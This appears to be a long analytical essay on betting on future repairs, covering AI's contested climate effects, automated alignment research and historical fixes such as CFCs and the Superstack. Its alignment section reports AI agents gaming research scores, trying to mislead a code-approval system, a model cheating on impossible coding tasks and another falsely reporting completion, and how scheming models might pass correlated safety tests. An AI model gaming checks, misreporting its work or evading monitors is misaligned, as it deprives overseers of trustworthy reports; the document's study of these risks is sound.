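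In an essay quoted the following month by Elsayed-Ali (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, similarly listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs that AI and abundant energy would bring. According to Sierra Club's *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren’t Being Counted*, Bill Gates made the more modest claim in 2024 that AI would speed up green solutions.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says the plan he pitched to investors in 2010 was to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else" (McDowell, 2026). He told Fortune (2026) that he expects a golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years, with new materials that solve the energy crisis through fusion or better solar power. He has also said that the energy AI uses will be "very small" compared with what it saves (UKTN, *High energy consumption of AI is ‘misnomer’, says DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, 2025).

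There is a serious argument for using AI against climate change. People switch to clean energy most readily when it is cheaper, and its price depends partly on discoveries about materials and batteries. If AI makes such discoveries much faster, restricting it could cause more emissions than it prevents. Suppose that restricting data centres prevented 0.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year for five years, but delayed by one year an invention that would prevent 5 billion tonnes a year. The restriction would then increase total emissions by 4 billion tonnes. The argument works only if the invention arrives and people use it.

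### From proofs to leaking wells

AI has become very good at solving hard problems. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the problem's size. Many results in computer science had assumed the hypothesis was true. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, published that month by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how a computer had checked the proof and how researchers posted simpler ones within days. After results like this, it is no longer reasonable to dismiss Schmidt's bet by claiming that AI cannot make real discoveries.

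DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is closer to practical use. Hassabis told McDowell's Stanford audience that laboratories had worked out about 150,000 protein structures in 50 years, while AlphaFold has predicted about 200 million. He chose the problem partly because it had a clear objective, which fits Sarewitz and Nelson's rule that people must be able to tell whether a technology works.

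GNoME, a DeepMind system, predicted more than 2 million crystal structures that might be useful in batteries or solar cells. In 2024 the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a selection and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Later systems may do much better, but someone will still have to make any new solar cell material, show that it lasts for decades outdoors and build factories to produce it.

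The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) already uses AI to find large methane leaks from oil and gas sites. Companies can often stop these leaks with a quick, ordinary repair if they know about them. Over 20 years, a tonne of methane warms the planet about 80 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Methane is invisible but absorbs certain infrared wavelengths, so a plume leaves a faint mark on satellite images. UNEP's model searches for these marks by comparing new images with older ones of the same site. Analysts check what it finds, and UNEP alerts the government and the company.

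The model's developers, including Gonzalo Mateo-García of UNEP, reported in 2025 that it found 78% of plumes at 697 sites outside its training data, with a false positive rate of 8%. The model had produced 1,015 alerts in 20 countries, and operators had permanently stopped six persistent leaks. One was at a previously unknown site in Libya. UNEP traced another, in Algeria, back to at least 1999 and compared its yearly effect on the climate with that of 500,000 cars.

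These cuts are real, and other satellites can confirm them. But in October 2025 UNEP said that governments and companies had responded to only 12% of its alerts, up from 1% a year earlier. AI has made leaks much easier to find, and the main difficulty now is getting their owners to act.

### How much AI could save

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Green and intelligent* that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in three sectors that now produce about half of the world's total. They expect data centres to add 0.4–1.6 billion tonnes a year. On these estimates, AI would reduce emissions overall even with the smallest saving and the largest increase from data centres.

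| Sector | What AI would do | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Get more electricity from existing solar and wind capacity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Make substitutes tastier and, in the best case, as cheap | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Encourage shared trips and make electric cars cheaper | 0.5–0.6 |

For meat substitutes and electric cars, the estimate depends on how quickly people adopt a new product. Stern and colleagues assume that adoption follows an S-curve, starting slowly, then speeding up, then slowing again as the market fills. They place each product on its curve by rating its affordability, attractiveness and accessibility on a five-step scale from –2 to +2. They weight the three ratings, add them up, and read the market share off the curve. They then repeat this with the ratings they think the products could reach by 2035 with the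 help of AI.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that price counts for 50% of the score, taste for 30% and availability for 20%. Without AI, a meat substitute rates –1 on price, –1 on taste and +1 on availability, for a score of –0.6. If AI raises its taste rating to +1, the score rises to 0, which the curve might convert into a market share of 25% instead of 10%. The size of AI's effect therefore comes from the researchers' judgment of how much AI will improve the taste.

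Food accounts for almost all of the range in the total. Stern and colleagues expect meat and dairy substitutes to reach 8–14% of the market by 2035 without AI, 18–33% with it, and 27–50% in a "highly ambitious" case. The top figure of 5.4 billion tonnes depends on the highly ambitious case, which would require people to change what they eat very quickly, even though they choose food out of habit as well as for its taste and price.

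The figure for power also seems optimistic, because it depends on AI raising the output of solar and wind farms by up to 20% for the same capacity. AI cannot increase the sunlight that solar farms receive. Better forecasts and smarter batteries help a grid waste less solar and wind power, but most grids waste far less than a fifth of it.

On the other hand, Stern and colleagues leave out the rest of the economy and any future improvement in AI, so their estimate could be too low. They are also more careful than the technology companies' consultants. Google and the consultancy BCG estimated that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030, but Stern and colleagues note that AI vendors carried out such studies without disclosing all of their methods.

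In 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) gave a lower estimate, that existing AI applications could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 if industries adopted them widely. It warned that nothing at present would ensure that they did. Stern similarly said, when the Grantham Research Institute announced his study, that companies may have only weak commercial reasons to use AI in these ways.

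### AI in the oil industry

Stern and colleagues deliberately excluded AI's use in polluting industries. In August 2026, Will Alpine, Holly Alpine, Nathan Geldner and Maksym Chepeliev examined that use in the same journal, *npj Climate Action*, and found that AI's uses in fossil fuels enable more emissions than its uses in renewable energy avoid. Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables* reports a net increase of 0.47–1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 1.2–4.8% of the world's energy-related emissions in 2024.

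Oil companies can use AI to find and extract more oil. Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution* cites a consultancy's estimate that AI can cut the time needed to process a seismic survey from a year to about two weeks. IET reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could lower the cost of drilling a new American well by about 30%. Another consultancy, Wood Mackenzie, thinks AI could give the industry access to 470 billion more barrels from existing fields. Based on McLaren's per-barrel emissions figures, producing and burning all that oil would release 200–270 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or five to seven years of the world's emissions, though some of the oil would replace oil from elsewhere.

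The researchers used a computer model of the world economy in which industries buy from one another and prices adjust until supply matches demand. They treated AI as a productivity gain, which lets an industry produce more from the same labour and equipment. More productive drilling makes oil and gas cheaper, so people burn more of them, while more productive wind and solar power replaces some fossil fuel. The researchers varied both gains across 64 scenarios and adjusted the results to match the IEA's projections for 2035.

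Fossil fuels have the advantage in this model mainly because the industry is so large. As a rough illustration, suppose fossil fuels supply 80 units of energy and renewables supply 15. If AI raises the output of both by 5%, that adds 4 units of fossil energy and 0.75 units of renewable energy. According to Inside Climate News, AI would have to improve renewables four to five times as much as oil and gas to keep emissions flat.

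Holly Alpine told Axios, in *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions*, that emissions fell only in scenarios where AI did nothing for fossil fuel productivity. This result partly reflects the choice of scenarios. If emissions would also fall when the gain for renewables was more than five times the gain for fossil fuels, then no scenario with a fossil fuel gain can have included a renewable gain that large. An AI-designed solar cell that halved the price of electricity might well exceed that ratio. The model leaves out breakthroughs of this kind, as well as fusion and long-duration storage. Michael Lazarus, a climate researcher who advised the authors, told Axios that he did not know how anyone could anticipate and model them.

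Two of the authors, Will and Holly Alpine, also have a cause to promote. They used to work at Microsoft and founded the Enabled Emissions Campaign in 2024 to hold technology companies responsible for helping the oil industry. Roberts (2026) describes in *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse* how Holly Alpine spent years urging Microsoft to cancel its oil and gas contracts before she resigned. Chepeliev is an economist at Purdue University who works on the underlying model. The Alpines' campaign is a reason to look closely at the productivity gains the authors assumed, though it does not discredit the result. The figures from Goldman Sachs and Wood Mackenzie are forecasts too, and forecasters have often been wrong about oil.

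The American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, responded that American companies are producing more energy while reducing emissions. The group was referring to emissions from the industry's own operations, but most of the carbon dioxide from a barrel of oil comes from burning it.

Both studies include AI's benefits for renewable power, so subtracting one result from the other would count those benefits twice. Removing the power sector from Stern and colleagues' estimate leaves savings of 1.4–3.6 billion tonnes. Subtracting both the net rise in the Alpine study and the emissions from data centres gives anything from a rise of 2.0 billion tonnes a year to a cut of 2.7 billion. The two methods are too different for this to be a proper estimate, but the range shows that even the direction of AI's effect is uncertain, and that much depends on how many people stop eating meat.

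### Growth from AI

AI could also raise emissions by making the world richer, since richer people buy more goods and use more energy. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate. They found that AI would worsen warming, even though they generously assumed that its direct applications would save 3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, about midway between Stern's estimate and the IEA's.

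In the first of two scenarios, AI affects growth about as much as earlier computers did, and income per person grows by 2.1% a year instead of slowing to 1.8% by 2100. This adds 0.1°C of warming by then. In the second, AI works like a new industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1%, and the world warms by an extra 0.8°C. Yearly emissions in 2100 are 62 billion tonnes without the added effect of AI, 76 billion in the first scenario and 111 billion in the second.

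In simplified form, the model calculates emissions before any climate policy as:

emissions = (1 – share saved by AI) × (emissions from ordinary capital + emissions from AI capital)

Capital here means machines, buildings and other equipment. If AI makes the total in the second bracket 50% larger, it must save a third of all emissions to keep them level, because two-thirds of 1.5 is 1. Ye and colleagues calculate that AI would have to cut the economy's carbon intensity by about 28% in the first future and 90% in the second to offset its own effect.

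The second future is hard to believe as a whole because it has AI transforming nearly every industry while governments keep carbon prices very low, starting from a worldwide average of $6 a tonne in 2020 and rising only 2.5% a year. An AI that more than doubled economic growth would probably also find much cheaper ways to make clean energy, and the model includes only part of that effect. The basic point is sound, though. Better technology does not lower emissions if people use the savings to produce and consume more, and a very successful AI would make that problem larger.

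Even without stronger climate policy, climate damage takes away only about a fifth of the economic benefit of AI in the first future and a quarter in the second. A well-chosen carbon tax reduces these losses to about 4% and 1%. The tax also makes investment in AI more worthwhile in the long run, because a damaged economy has less use for AI. Governments can let companies build AI and charge them, along with everyone else, for the carbon they emit. This is a good answer to Schmidt, who presented the choice as one between betting on AI and constraining it.

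Without such a policy, AI's usefulness could itself keep fossil fuels in use. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) describes an "adaptation trap" in a theoretical model of one AI developer and one government. As the climate worsens, people need AI more to cope with the effects, for example by forecasting floods. That demand makes it worthwhile to run the most powerful AI even when some of its electricity comes from coal or gas. Cheaper renewable power can worsen the trap by encouraging more AI use, unless it becomes cheap enough to replace the fossil power completely. The result depends on how quickly AI's value rises compared with its energy use, which nobody yet knows.

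### What companies offer as evidence

In *The AI Climate Hoax*, climate analyst Ketan Joshi (2026) checked the evidence behind prominent claims that AI benefits the climate. Of these claims, 26% cited published academic research, 36% cited nothing, and the rest relied on weaker sources, such as company websites.

Joshi also found that most of the claims concerned "traditional" AI, meaning fairly small systems that do one job, while most of the growth in energy use comes from generative AI such as chatbots. He found no case of a consumer chatbot substantially and verifiably cutting emissions. UNEP's methane model fits this pattern, since it does a narrow job on free satellite images. It would work just as well if companies had built far fewer data centres.

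Joshi is a critic of the industry, and a claim without a citation can still be true. His distinction is also becoming less clear, because the systems that now solve open problems in mathematics are closely related to the ones behind chatbots. If these systems design a better battery, generative AI will deserve some of the credit, but a company that claims that credit today is relying on a forecast.

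AI's environmental harms are easier to document than its benefits. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, cite Google's own report that its emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite more efficient equipment and more renewable power. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and the IEA expects their consumption to double by 2030. *Scenario-based forecasting of the global energy demand and carbon footprint* projects that emissions from AI will be 16.6 times as high in 2050 as in 2024 if present trends continue. Projections that far ahead are unreliable, but this one fits poorly with Hassabis's argument that companies train a model once and can then run it very cheaply, because even a small amount of energy per answer adds up when billions of people and programs use the model.

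### Whether the promise makes people less careful

Schmidt's remark is close to a textbook case of moral hazard, since he used the prospect of a later remedy as a reason not to restrain a harmful activity now. It is less clear whether ordinary people reason the same way.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could greatly reduce the energy used in buildings. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses. In each group, half saw the claim credited to a scientific study and half saw it credited to a news article. A control group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions on scales from –100 to +100.

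The favourable texts raised people's optimism about AI's effect on the environment by about 21 points. Brodeur and colleagues state in their summary that these texts also lowered support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, but the evidence for this is weak. Support fell by 4.2 points from an average of about 42, and a drop at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if the texts had no effect. Among the favourable texts, only the version that credited a news article produced a drop that was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, at 6.0 points. The unfavourable texts raised support by 5.4 points, which was also significant at that level.

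Even a clear result would not have settled the matter, because Brodeur and colleagues asked about regulating AI companies, not whether people still wanted to cut emissions in general. Someone who has just read that AI saves energy has some reason to see less need for such regulation. The researchers also measured opinions immediately after people read a single paragraph, as in most of the geoengineering experiments.

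Another of their findings supports Joshi's complaint about mixing different kinds of AI. People who read the favourable text became 8 points more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, although the text was about saving energy in buildings. The good reputation of one kind of AI can apparently help to sell another.

Surveys have found a stronger link between faith in technology and unwillingness to act. *Techno-Optimism Reduces Willingness to Address Climate Change* uses answers from 23,395 people in the Netherlands and defines techno-optimism as the belief that new technology alone is enough to deal with climate change. It estimates that this belief makes people 18.7% less likely to be willing to give 1% of their monthly household income to address the problem. The effect was much smaller on the political right, where few people were willing to pay anyway.

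This was a survey, not an experiment. The researchers used a statistical model to control for other differences between optimists and everyone else, which works only if they identified the important ones. The cause could also run the other way, since people who do not want to pay have a motive to believe that technology will solve the problem. *Techno-optimistic scientists take fewer climate actions* reports a similar pattern, and the same doubt applies. Neither survey tested belief in AI specifically. Optimism also gives people a reason to do nothing else only if they believe that technology will be enough, not just that it will help.

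The American public does not seem to believe that AI will remedy environmental damage. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) reports that nearly twice as many Americans expect AI to hurt the environment as expect it to help, and that 72% are at least somewhat concerned about its effects. People who doubt the remedy are unlikely to become careless about the environment because of it.

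As with geoengineering, the greater danger probably comes from companies and governments. Joshi reports that American power companies now name demand from data centres as a key reason for missing climate targets and keeping coal plants open longer. The companies might have done this even if nobody had said AI would solve climate change, because data centres are profitable customers. But the promise gives an excuse to governments that don't want to refuse them, and the coal plants will have emitted their carbon dioxide whether or not AI later finds a remedy.

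## Using AI to make later AI safe

AI developers also expect AI to deal with a danger that AI creates. A system far more capable than its developers could do great harm if it pursued aims they never intended, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out. To researchers, "alignment" means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, including when nobody is watching. In automated alignment research, AI systems do the research meant to make AI systems, including their own successors, safe.

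Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI a growing role in their published safety plans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes the goal of OpenAI's former "superalignment" team, which was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that once its Claude models are better at alignment research than the best people, it "might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors". A company that builds more powerful systems now because it expects AI to align them later is relying on a future repair.

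### From one generation to the next

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sets out a typical version of the plan, which draws on proposals by Carlsmith, Joshua Clymer and Jan Leike. Bowkis, Buhl and their colleagues are critics of the plan who work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

Developers first build agents, AI systems that can work through long tasks on their own. The agents write code, run experiments and look for flaws in other models. The developers confirm that these agents are not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. People and agents then gather evidence about the next, slightly more capable generation. If the evidence is good enough, the developers release the new agents and put them to work on the generation after that. Once agents outperform people at every relevant task, people hand them the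 main responsibility for the research.

The first agent, Agent 0, helps show that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on, in principle up to systems far beyond human ability. Each round ends with an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. Early on, people choose the questions and interpret the results. Later, agents propose new lines of research, and people act more like a funding body that reads the reports.

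A scheming Agent 0 could sabotage everything that came after it. Small risks also add up. If each of ten handovers independently has a 98% chance of going well, the chance that all ten go well is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

### The case for handing over

Supporters think human researchers should concentrate on aligning an AI slightly better at research than they are, and let it align the far more capable systems. A weaker system is easier to test. Agents that work ten times as fast as people could do five years of research in six months. They could also study the advanced systems directly, whereas people today have to guess what those systems will be like.

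Supporters also compare the agents with the people they would replace, who make mistakes, leak secrets and get tired. Human oversight may become a formality anyway. If agents completed 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, they would do about 20 years of one person's work daily, and whoever approved it would do so without real review. On this view, developers should hand over when the agents are at least as capable and as trustworthy as the people. Trustworthiness is harder to check than capability, because an agent that behaves well in tests might behave differently once it is in charge.

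The supporters propose taking small steps to keep errors from accumulating. If each generation of agents notices and repairs small faults in the next, errors need not build up as they do in the ten handovers above. Similarly, a ball in a bowl rolls back to the middle after a gentle push but goes over the rim after a hard one. This may be right, but nobody knows whether AI systems correct small errors in this way. An agent whose judgment had drifted a little might well miss the same drift in its successor.

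### A year or less

Cotra argues that people have often used a technology against the problems it created. Criminals use cars to escape, but police also use cars to catch them. Computers made hacking possible, and defenders now use computers to find weaknesses automatically. She thinks people can picture a new technology's dangers in more detail than the responses it will make possible, and that this makes the future look worse than it is.

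The police can rely on their cars because a car, unlike a misaligned AI, has no aims of its own. Cotra accepts that misalignment would be a huge obstacle to using AI for alignment research and for other protective work. For example, an AI that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have a reason to do poor work on defences against one.

There may also be very little time. Cotra thinks that once AI has automated most AI research, the world might by default have about 12 months before AI becomes uncontrollably powerful, though she also mentions two years and six years. By comparison, governments took nearly twenty years to act on the known harm from HFCs.

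The plan can work only if AI is good enough to help but not yet too dangerous for at least six months or so, and people notice that this period has begun. It fails if AI becomes vastly more capable within days or weeks, or if AI becomes brilliant at making AI more powerful while remaining poor at everything else. Cotra is still fairly optimistic, partly because much safety research closely resembles the machine learning research that AI already does well.

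### What automated researchers have achieved

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem that imitates people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days improving known methods and reached 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

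Their methods did not always work elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one scored 94% on mathematics but 47% on computer code, and that the second-best made results on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a commercial Claude model, the score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance.

The agents also gamed the scoring. To find the right answer to a question with two options, they submitted their predictions twice, changing only that answer, and kept whichever version scored higher. Wen and colleagues detected and disqualified such entries, but they admit that none of them had predicted these tricks.

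The best evidence for the plan so far came in August from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each behaviour, a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature and proposed ways to train a small model. A monitoring system checked the code for each method, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model. The agents shared their results and tried again for up to 48 hours.

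The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (new score – old score) ÷ (perfect score – old score)

A model that went from 40 to 70 out of 100 would have closed half the gap. The researchers used three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for each failure and combined the scores using the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. Scores of 80%, 80% and 0% average 53%, but their geometric mean is zero, so an agent could not do well by ignoring a difficult test. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

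According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The trained models nearly always behaved better when tested with Petri, a tool that puts a model through difficult simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea for each, taking 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

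Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have been lucky. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, and a researcher might have fixed that kind of fault after one trial. Anthropic's summary also contrasts 85% for the agents on deception with 20% for human researchers, but the human figure is an average of six people's proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

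The agents still have practical advantages. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour, and few people would want to try 150 methods in two days.

In a trial closer to the plan itself, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The researchers used the same audit to guide the search and to report the result, so this is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen benchmarks. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index of AI capability, though the plan requires only small steps between models.

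A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for cheating, and the researchers excluded them. In 26 of these, the agent reran an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. In 10, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in 8, it tried to mislead the system that approved its code. Some attempts involved more than one of these.

That is a low rate, but it includes only the cheating that the monitor found, and the monitor ran on the same model as the agents. The monitor could also read the agents' reasoning, where Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal what it is doing. Anthropic warns that future models might not do so.

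### Research without a score

These experiments worked because someone had decided in advance what would count as success, which is partly why Chen and colleagues chose their task. A rare or new kind of failure may have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running experiments, the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, and making a particular system more aligned, which is closer to engineering. Conceptual work, which includes designing benchmarks, is harder to automate because there is no reliable sign of progress. If the available measures are poor, optimising for them could produce a less aligned system than following the developers' best guess would. American power companies similarly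 optimised for a poor measure when they met limits on ground-level pollution by building taller chimneys.

Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He would start with research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, then use a huge amount of it to help automate the rest safely. Whether this works depends on how much the checkable research helps with the rest.

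Bowkis and colleagues think this gap could be disastrous. They argue that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no agent intends sabotage. Developers cannot test a powerful AI by putting it in a position to do serious harm, so they have to test something else, such as its honesty in an artificial setting, and then judge how far the result applies to the real case.

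People are often bad at such judgments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. Later experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity corrected them, but a developer who wrongly releases a dangerous AI may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

Training can also hide errors, because developers reward research that human reviewers approve. Suppose a body of research has 80 errors that are easy to spot and 20 that are hard. If reviewers catch 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, they find 74 and miss 26. Suppose training then teaches the agents to avoid all the easy errors. Reviewers now miss 18 errors and find only two, so they may conclude that the research is nearly flawless. The research has improved, but a good review is now much weaker evidence that few errors remain.

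Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might put the word "scheming" in a test file's name, which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Some later research may rest on ideas that people cannot follow, a possibility Anthropic calls "alien science".

Some errors are already common. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing them in 29% of cases. Testers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible. They would not know the right answer in advance when judging whether an argument about a new AI's motives was sound.

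### Ten tests with the same flaw

Even if each piece of research is sound on its own terms, developers can go wrong when they combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, they could all fail together.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose developers initially think there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming. They give it ten tests. An honest model passes every test, while a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each one. The new model passes all ten. If *p* is the chance that a scheming model would do that, the chance that this one is scheming is now:

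0.1 × *p* ÷ (0.1 × *p* + 0.9)

If the tests are independent, *p* is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Suppose instead that all ten tests rely on the model being unable to tell when it is being tested, and that there is a 10% chance that a scheming model can tell, in which case it passes them all. The chance of passing all ten is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024, or just over 10%.

| How the tests are related | Chance that a scheming model passes all ten | Chance that a model that passed is scheming |
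|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 1,024 | About 1 in 9,200 |
| 10% chance of a shared flaw | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 90 |
| All give the same result | 1 in 2 | 1 in 19 |

A developer who overlooked that the tests might share a flaw would underestimate the risk about a hundredfold. Ten more tests with the same flaw would lower the chance of scheming only from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 91, while one test without it would roughly halve that chance. The backup generators at Fukushima also shared a weakness.

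In practice nobody would know the 10% figure, or even that the tests shared an assumption. Agents with the same model and training data may share blind spots, and they can produce far more papers than people could check for hidden connections between them. A developer could ask an agent to pick the few studies that matter most, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

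Researchers are working on ways to break hard judgments into easier ones, for instance by having two AIs debate a claim in front of a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but they think existing methods do not properly handle pieces of evidence that depend on one another. They suggest borrowing from safety engineers, who sometimes map these dependencies.

Nobody has yet shown that automated research contains more hidden errors than human research. Bowkis and colleagues give plausible reasons to expect that it will, though they accept that human researchers also share training, fashions and assumptions. They propose experiments to test this. In one, agents would work on research problems that people solved only after the agents' training data ended, so that researchers could compare the agents' conclusions with known answers.

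### Whether the plan admits defeat

Some critics object more simply that a company expecting AI to solve alignment is admitting it does not know how to solve the problem itself. The company is using an untried method on a problem of unknown difficulty, and failure could be catastrophic. These critics think companies should say so openly and support a worldwide halt until someone can show that going further is safe.

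Supporters can reply that researchers working without AI would still have to judge a system's motives from indirect tests and combine evidence that shares hidden assumptions, and would do so more slowly. They can also point out that people usually want better tools because a problem is unsolved.

The reply is a good reason to use AI for alignment research, but not to build the next, more powerful system before that research has succeeded. A developer can have today's agents work on alignment and wait for the results. If the agents and their human colleagues know they have not found a solution, the developer can still stop. But a developer who accepts a convincing but wrong assessment will not know to stop, and a developer in a hurry is more likely to accept one.

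In her own version of the plan, Cotra hopes developers will pause at the brink and move as much AI labour as possible from making AI more powerful to protecting people from it. She told 80,000 Hours that 12 months is "just not enough time". A company that paused alone could lose its lead to a competitor, so she hopes clear evidence of how little time is left would persuade the companies to coordinate.

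## What separates repairs that worked from repairs that did harm

Developers have only just begun to use AI to make later AI safe, so most of the evidence about relying on repairs comes from older industries. The table compares ten cases. "Harm" means the damage that a repair caused or exposed. For repairs that have not arrived, it means the damage that people expected them to deal with.

| Repair | Kind | When people detected the harm | Could they reverse it? | Could they compare treated with untreated? | Who paid if it failed | Result |
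|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs for toxic refrigerants | Replacement | First warning after 44 years | Mostly, over decades | No | Everyone | Safer kitchens, ozone loss |
| HFCs and HFOs for CFCs | Replacement | Before wide use | Mostly, but not TFA | No | Everyone | Ozone recovering, smaller new harms |
| GenX for PFOA | Replacement | Regulator before sale, public 8 years later | Hardly | No | People drinking the water | Similar harm, weak correction |
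| Sudbury's Superstack | Dilution | Within ten years | Partly | Partly, during shutdowns | Lakes and people downwind | Harm moved elsewhere |
| Sulphur cuts at power stations and smelters | Capture or cleaner fuel | Expected beforehand | No, but it is small | Only in models | Everyone | Large health gains, some warming exposed |
| Detergent in Cornwall | Clean-up | Within months | Yes, in up to 15 years | Yes | Shore life | Worse than oil alone |
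| Hot water in Alaska | Clean-up | Within about two years | Mostly, over years | Yes | Shore life | More initial damage |
| American waste repository | Promised clean-up | Known from the start | Waste mostly contained | Only roughly, with Finland | Taxpayers | Decades late, little harm so far |
| Large-scale carbon removal | Promised clean-up | Shortfall already visible | Only partly | Only in models | Later generations | Far behind the plans |
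| Solar geoengineering | Masking | Not yet used | Unknown | Only in models | Later generations | Unknown |

The people who chose a repair rarely suffered much when it went wrong. Successful repairs also put other people at risk, so this can't explain why they turned out better. Carbon removal is an extreme case, because many of the people who would suffer if it failed are not yet born. The climate scientists Chris Field and Katharine Mach, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *Carbon Removal Is No Quick Fix*, warn that later generations could be left with both the climate damage and the bill.

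Being able to compare treated with untreated places made a clearer difference. Biologists in Cornwall and Alaska could look at shores that crews had left alone, and they knew about the damage within about two years. There was no atmosphere without CFCs to use for comparison. Part of the reason the shore damage was found sooner is that limpets die quickly and visibly, but a comparison also makes the cause much harder to dispute.

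### Where the Sarewitz and Nelson rules help

Flue-gas scrubbers do well on all three of Sarewitz and Nelson's rules. The limestone reacts directly with the sulphur dioxide, instruments in the chimney measure what is left, and engineers could keep improving a standard design. Washing beaches does badly, especially on the rule that people must be able to agree about the effects, because a washed shore can look clean when most of its animals are dead.

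The rules are also a good guide to what to promise. According to Arizona State University, Sarewitz and Nelson wanted research that doesn't meet the rules to be presented as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure. Climate modellers instead put bioenergy with carbon capture into official scenarios when it had hardly any standard technology to improve.

However, CFCs would have passed these rules easily. Almudi and colleagues propose that experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule and combine the scores, for example by multiplying them, so that a zero on any rule gives a total of zero. As a replacement for ammonia in 1930, CFCs would have scored close to 1 on all three rules, and so close to 1 in total. The Superstack would have scored well too, because it reduced sulphur dioxide near the smelter.

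Those scores would have been fair, but the rules only help predict whether a technology will solve its intended problem. They don't account for new problems it creates elsewhere. They also can't explain why Finland has licensed a waste repository and the United States has not, since the two countries planned broadly similar technology.

### What the successes have in common

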